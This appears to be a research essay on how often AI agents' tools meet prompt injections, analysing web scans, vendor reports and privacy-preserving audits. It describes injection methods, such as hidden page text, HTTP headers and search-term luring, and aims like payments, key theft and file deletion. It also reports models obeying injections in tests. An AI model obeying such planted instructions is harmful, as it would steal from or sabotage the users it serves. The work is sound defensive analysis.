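Companies have good reasons not to release the logs themselves. Tool results contain customers' messages, staff files and business records, and the people who wrote them may never have dealt with the company that holds the log. Removing names isn't enough, since a complaint about a particular delivery can still identify someone. Logs can also contain working credentials. MCPHunt planted fake credentials and later found them in the arguments of ordinary tool calls, and real ones would be logged the same way.

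Companies also have commercial reasons not to publish these measurements. Logs reveal what a company's customers do and how its agents work, and a detailed table of exposed fields would show attackers which fields they can write to. A high rate could also look like a security failure, even though it is expected for an agent that answers emails from the public. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, lists auditing that protects privacy among the field's open problems.

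A company could keep its logs private and publish only totals. Outside researchers would write the program that labels and counts the calls, the company would run it on its own machines, and a reviewer would check the totals before release. The researchers couldn't look at odd cases, so an expert inside the company would have to check a sample of the labels and publish the error rates. The company should also state the share of unknown fields, whether it counted before or after filtering, and which canaries never arrived. It could group tools into broad categories so that attackers learn less from the results.

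Exact totals can still reveal something about one person, especially if the company publishes new ones every week. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise to each total. A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution with

scale = the most that one person can change the total ÷ ε,

where a smaller ε gives more privacy. Suppose the company counts exposed sessions among 10,000, includes at most 20 sessions per user and sets ε to 1. The scale is 20, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 28 sessions (√2 × 20). That changes the session rate by only about 0.3 percentage points. For a rare tool that appears in 50 sessions, the same noise would make the result useless, so the company would have to combine it with others.

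Readers would still have to trust that the company counted honestly. In the log kept by Chinaei's monitor, each entry contains a hash, a short code computed from the previous entry, so an altered entry no longer matches the hash in the next one. If the company published the latest hash each day, an auditor could later check that nobody had rewritten the log, but the hashes wouldn't show whether the company had recorded every call. Wang and colleagues found that protection against tampering was reported for few of the systems they reviewed.

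## How much hostile content tools meet today

An exposure rate measures how often an outsider could change what a tool returns. How often someone has planted something hostile there is a separate quantity, and the two are related as follows:

hostile rate per call = exposure rate × share of exposed calls that return a hostile value.

Both factors have to use the same unit. If the exposure rate is per call, a mailbox search that returns 20 emails counts once, no matter how many of them are hostile.

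An operator can measure the first factor from its own settings and logs. The second depends on what attackers do, and most of the published evidence comes from scans of public web pages, which don't cover email, tickets or logs. Suppose 20% of an agent's calls return a web page and 30% return an email. If 1 page in 124,000 is hostile (the rate in the best scan so far) and 1 email in 5,000 is hostile (a rate invented for this example), web pages contribute about 1.6 hostile values per million calls and emails contribute 60, so the total depends almost entirely on the invented rate.

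### One page in 124,000

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) appears to contain the only published count of hostile web pages with a usable denominator. The researchers mainly used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and processed about half of its October 2025 crawl, or 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They also searched Censys and Shodan, which scan IP addresses and so can find servers that no web page links to.

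Their method had four steps:

1. They collected phrases typical of prompt injections from research papers and industry reports, then swapped in alternative verbs and nouns to produce 3,963 phrases.
2. They searched all the Common Crawl pages for these phrases and found 27,860 matches.
3. They recorded where each match appeared and the text around it, and grouped matches that had the same structure.
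4. They accepted every match in an HTTP header (technical information that a server sends ahead of a page), because ordinary headers are very unlikely to contain such phrases. Two reviewers judged the other matches, partly in groups, by whether the text was an instruction to a machine or merely discussed one, as a security tutorial would.

More than half of the Common Crawl matches turned out to be harmless. The confirmed injections were distributed as follows:

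| Source | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 12,075 | 9,676 | 285 |
| Censys | 2,771 | 1,868 | 1,700 |
| Shodan | 541 | 178 | 155 |
| All three, without duplicates | 15,387 | 11,722 | 2,042 |

Only the Common Crawl figures can be turned into a rate, because the researchers retrieved only matching results from the other two services. Dividing 9,676 pages by 1.2 billion gives about 8 per million, or 1 page in 124,000. For hosts, the rate is 1 in 87,000. The paper's abstract puts the combined number of pages next to the 1.2 billion addresses, which could lead readers to divide one by the other. The same mistake would be worse for hosts, making the rate seven times too high.

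The page rate also depends heavily on a few websites. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections into 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95% of cases. The most common one, which tells a model to drop its instructions and return random numbers, appears on 2,722 pages across 373 hosts. But five of the ten most common templates each appear on only one or two hosts, and together they cover up to 3,368 pages. One template, a request for a story, appears on 1,463 pages across two hosts. If those two hosts had been in the half of the crawl that the researchers didn't process, the page rate could have been about 15% lower.

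On Common Crawl, 5,408 of these injections were in HTTP headers, so a tool that returns only the page itself, like the fetch_html example, would not return them. That leaves at most 6,667 pages, or 1 in 180,000.

Whether an agent sees an injection also depends on the form in which its tool returns the page. Across all three sources, 4,608 injections were in ordinary page elements such as paragraphs. When Khodayari and colleagues loaded these pages in January 2026, only 236 of the injections were visible to a human reader. Another 2,703 were present but hidden, for example in text the same colour as the background. Most of the rest had disappeared from their pages, or at least from the version that the researchers' browser received. A tool that extracts all the text from a page's code could return the hidden injections, while an agent that works from screenshots would miss most of them.

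### Who plants the instructions, and why

Two researchers grouped the injections by meaning and labelled each group with its apparent aims and the kind of AI system it seemed to target. An injection can have several aims, so the rows below overlap:

| Apparent aim | Injections | Pages | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the system, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 | 7,311 | Programs that collect web data |
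| Protect personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 3,358 | Programs that collect web data |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 2,356 | Data collectors, and agents that fill in forms |
| Override instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 1,460 | Any |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 1,257 | AI search, and software that screens job applicants |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Customer-support agents, and agents that carry out tasks |

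Much of this hostile content comes from website owners who don't want AI systems to copy their work. Their instructions still count as hostile values because they are meant to manipulate an agent. A shopping agent that returns random numbers has failed its user, whatever the owner intended.

At most 151 pages are relevant to an operator who worries mainly about theft and sabotage. These are the 141 pages in the disruption category with injected commands, such as ones to delete files or database tables, and the 10 pages that try to steal data. Even if all of them came from Common Crawl, that would be about 1 page in 8 million. Adding the promotional injections raises the figure to at most 1 in 850,000.

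About 81% of the Common Crawl injections came from the website's own operator. That operator is an outsider to an agent that may open any page. But if a company lets its agent open only websites it trusts, the greater concern is what other people post there. Injections appeared in job adverts, marketplace listings and similar contributions on 2,058 pages across 25 hosts, and in comments and other user posts on 127 pages across 81 hosts. The rate for this last group should be calculated over the pages where strangers can post, but the study doesn't report how many there are. Dividing by all 1.2 billion pages in the crawl would understate the rate, since many don't accept comments.

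### A 32% rise without a count

Google also scanned Common Crawl and published its findings in April 2026. Its researchers searched monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages for common injection phrases. They used Gemini, Google's language model, to classify each match by its intent and by whether the text was out of place in the document, then reviewed the results by hand.

Google's findings broadly agree with those of Khodayari and colleagues. Google found pranks, instructions meant to improve AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, and attempts to keep AI agents away. One website tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data, and some websites with commands to delete the user's files. Most of the malicious examples looked like experiments or pranks by individual website owners, and few used the more advanced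 methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

Google reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but gives no absolute counts. The rise could have been from 25 cases to 33, which chance could easily explain, or from 25,000 to 33,000, which it couldn't. Even the larger rise might come from one large website that added the same text to all its pages. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the snapshots. At the same rate per page, a snapshot of 3 billion pages would contain about 50% more cases than one of 2 billion.

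Khodayari and colleagues took pages that contained an injection in October 2025 and looked up older copies in the Internet Archive. Of the copies from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection, so many injections last a long time. But these data can't show whether injections are becoming more common, because they leave out pages whose injections had been removed by October 2025.

In the same week as Google, the security company Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten live websites the company found by searching for phrases such as "If you are an LLM". The instructions were in code comments on four sites, in hidden page elements on four, in metadata on one and in plain view on one. One example gives an agent step-by-step directions for sending $5,000 through PayPal. Others try to get an agent to reveal an API key,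 make a donation or delete files.

Some of the ten are much less threatening. One asks AI systems to credit the website's author, and another tells them to refuse to discuss the page and to write a poem instead. The one that asks for an API key also mentions a "flag", the thing players look for in security puzzles, so it may belong to an exercise. Sewani doesn't say how many pages Forcepoint examined, so these examples show what people have tried but not how often. According to Khodayari and colleagues, neither Google's post nor Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, another industry report on injections found on real websites, estimates how common injections are on the public web.

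Some news coverage claimed more than the scans showed. Freestone (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, writes that Google and Forcepoint reported attacks against production AI systems. Both companies found hostile text on web pages, but neither measured whether a production agent had read or obeyed it.

### What the scans miss

Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that disallow crawlers, so it contains little social media. Google says that injections have appeared on social media and that it will study them separately. Excluding sites that disallow crawlers may also lower the measured rate, because many of the injections come from site owners who object to automated copying, and those owners are probably more likely to block Common Crawl.

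The web scans also can't reach a company's mailboxes, support tickets, shared documents or databases, so we can't tell from them whether the hostile share there is higher or lower than on the web. Only the sender, the recipient and the services that carry an email can see it. The share could be much higher, because an attacker can email a particular company's agent instead of waiting for the agent to find a page. It could also be lower if filters remove most hostile messages.

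Even on public pages, the phrase lists match only familiar wording, so they can miss instructions that are disguised, written in another language or contained in an image. A website can also show an injection only to visitors that look like AI agents and send Common Crawl a clean page. The searches also don't cover false information without instructions, such as a fake review, although it was enough to mislead the agents in ToxicBench.

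Khodayari and colleagues therefore present their count as a lower bound. The size of the undercount is unknown because nobody has measured what share of hostile pages their phrase list catches. If the list caught one in ten and every confirmed case was genuine, the true rate would be about 1 in 12,400.

### Pages crawled and pages visited

A crawl counts every page once, whether nobody reads it or a million agents do. The rate that an agent meets depends on where it goes:

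hostile share of fetched pages = Σ v_i h_i,

where v_i is the share of the agent's fetches that go to page i, and h_i is 1 if that page is hostile and 0 otherwise. The figure of 1 in 124,000 assumes that every page in the crawl is equally likely to be fetched.

Real agents probably visit some pages much more often than others. Khodayari and colleagues found fewer injections among the 10,000 most popular websites than among less popular ones, and injections were concentrated between ranks 100,000 and 1 million. Job listing, shopping and web hosting sites had higher injection rates, even among some of the more popular websites. An agent that mostly reads the documentation of well-known software might therefore encounter fewer injections than the crawl suggests, while one that compares job adverts might encounter more.

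Attackers can also influence which websites agents visit. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes a website that the security company Zscaler found in 2026. The website advertised a Python library and contained hidden search terms, including one about fixing an error, to raise its position in search results. It also contained hidden instructions for AI agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency. A crawl would count this website as only one or a few pages, but a coding agent that searched for that error might find it near the top of the results.

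### Ox Security's 22%

Ox Security, a company that sells security products, reports a much larger percentage. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Ox analysed 542,207 software components between July and October 2026 and found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of flagged MCP servers. Tool poisoning usually means putting instructions in a tool's description to manipulate the agent.

Ox calculated the 22% only among MCP servers that it had already flagged as suspicious. The rate among all the servers analysed is 22% multiplied by the share that Ox flagged, so it would be 0.22% if Ox flagged 1% of them and 2.2% if it flagged 10%. The magazine gives neither the number of MCP servers analysed nor the number flagged. The 542,207 components can't serve as the denominator because they also include JavaScript packages, Python packages and agent skills (sets of instructions that users can add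 to an agent).

Even with the right denominator, the 22% figure would mostly measure harm by servers' publishers rather than by outsiders. Ox reports that 82% of the malicious servers were already malicious in the first version it observed, which suggests that their publishers usually meant harm from the start. A mailbox server from an honest publisher would not count toward the 22%, even if it returned a hostile email every day.

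Island, another vendor, reports that 0.8% of servers, or 1 in 123, return output with deceptive terminal codes, which can hide text or clear the screen. This is a share of servers in general instead of suspicious ones, which changes the scale of the figure. These codes mainly deceive the person reading the terminal, so the 0.8% isn't a rate of prompt injection and can't be compared with Ox's 22%.

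### Does rarity make exposure unimportant?

If an agent fetched 200 random pages from the crawl each month, it would fetch a hostile one about once every 52 years. With hostile values this rare, an operator might reasonably ask why it should care how many of its agent's tool values outsiders could change.

Most of the hostile pages would probably also fail to manipulate a good model. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in only 81 of 5,200 trials (1.6%). The two closed-source models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, did so in 5 of 800. However, some models' compliance rates were low partly because they failed to produce usable answers on long pages, and the agents had no tools that could have caused harm when they followed an injection.

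There is fairly good evidence that explicit injections were rare on public web pages in late 2025. The evidence of rarity is much weaker for other channels and later dates, and the argument that exposure is unimportant depends on injections staying rare.

The usual reply is that the hostile share is low because attacks haven't been profitable, and that attackers will target whatever agents read once attacks become profitable. Google makes a similar argument, saying that attackers weigh costs against benefits, that more capable agents are more valuable targets, and that attackers can now use AI to automate their work. It expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

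Zscaler found a website built for AI agents, with terms that would attract them and a request for a payment that an agent might be allowed to make. SC Media reports that Zscaler linked the same attacker to ten code repositories for similar websites. When Zscaler gave 26 models a browser and a payment tool in a test environment, four paid. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, also reports that criminals are developing tools for attacking agents, which could make such attacks easier to try.

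There is much less evidence that such attacks make money. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received some money, but no payment matched the amount the website requested, so Zscaler found no sign that an agent outside the test had paid. The 32% rise Google reported is also weak support without the underlying counts. The reply is therefore a forecast, though a plausible one, since anyone can publish a page or send an email in minutes.

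For decisions about an agent's permissions, the reply seems stronger than the argument from rarity. An operator may need weeks to find out which applications fill a database column or to separate a payment tool from a web browser, and the hostile share could rise faster than that. A low average across the web also does little to protect a company that an attacker has targeted, because the attacker needs to reach only one agent. Although hostile pages are rare for any one agent, 100,000 agents that each fetched 200 random pages a month would together meet about 160 of them.

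The rarity of hostile pages matters more when an operator decides how to respond to alarms. Suppose a detector catches every hostile page but also flags 1 safe page in 1,000. If 1 page in 124,000 is hostile, the detector would raise about 124 false alarms for each real one. An operator that blocked every flagged page would lose only 0.1% of safe pages, which may be acceptable. If staff reviewed each flagged page instead, they would see almost only false alarms and might well approve a hostile page out of habit.
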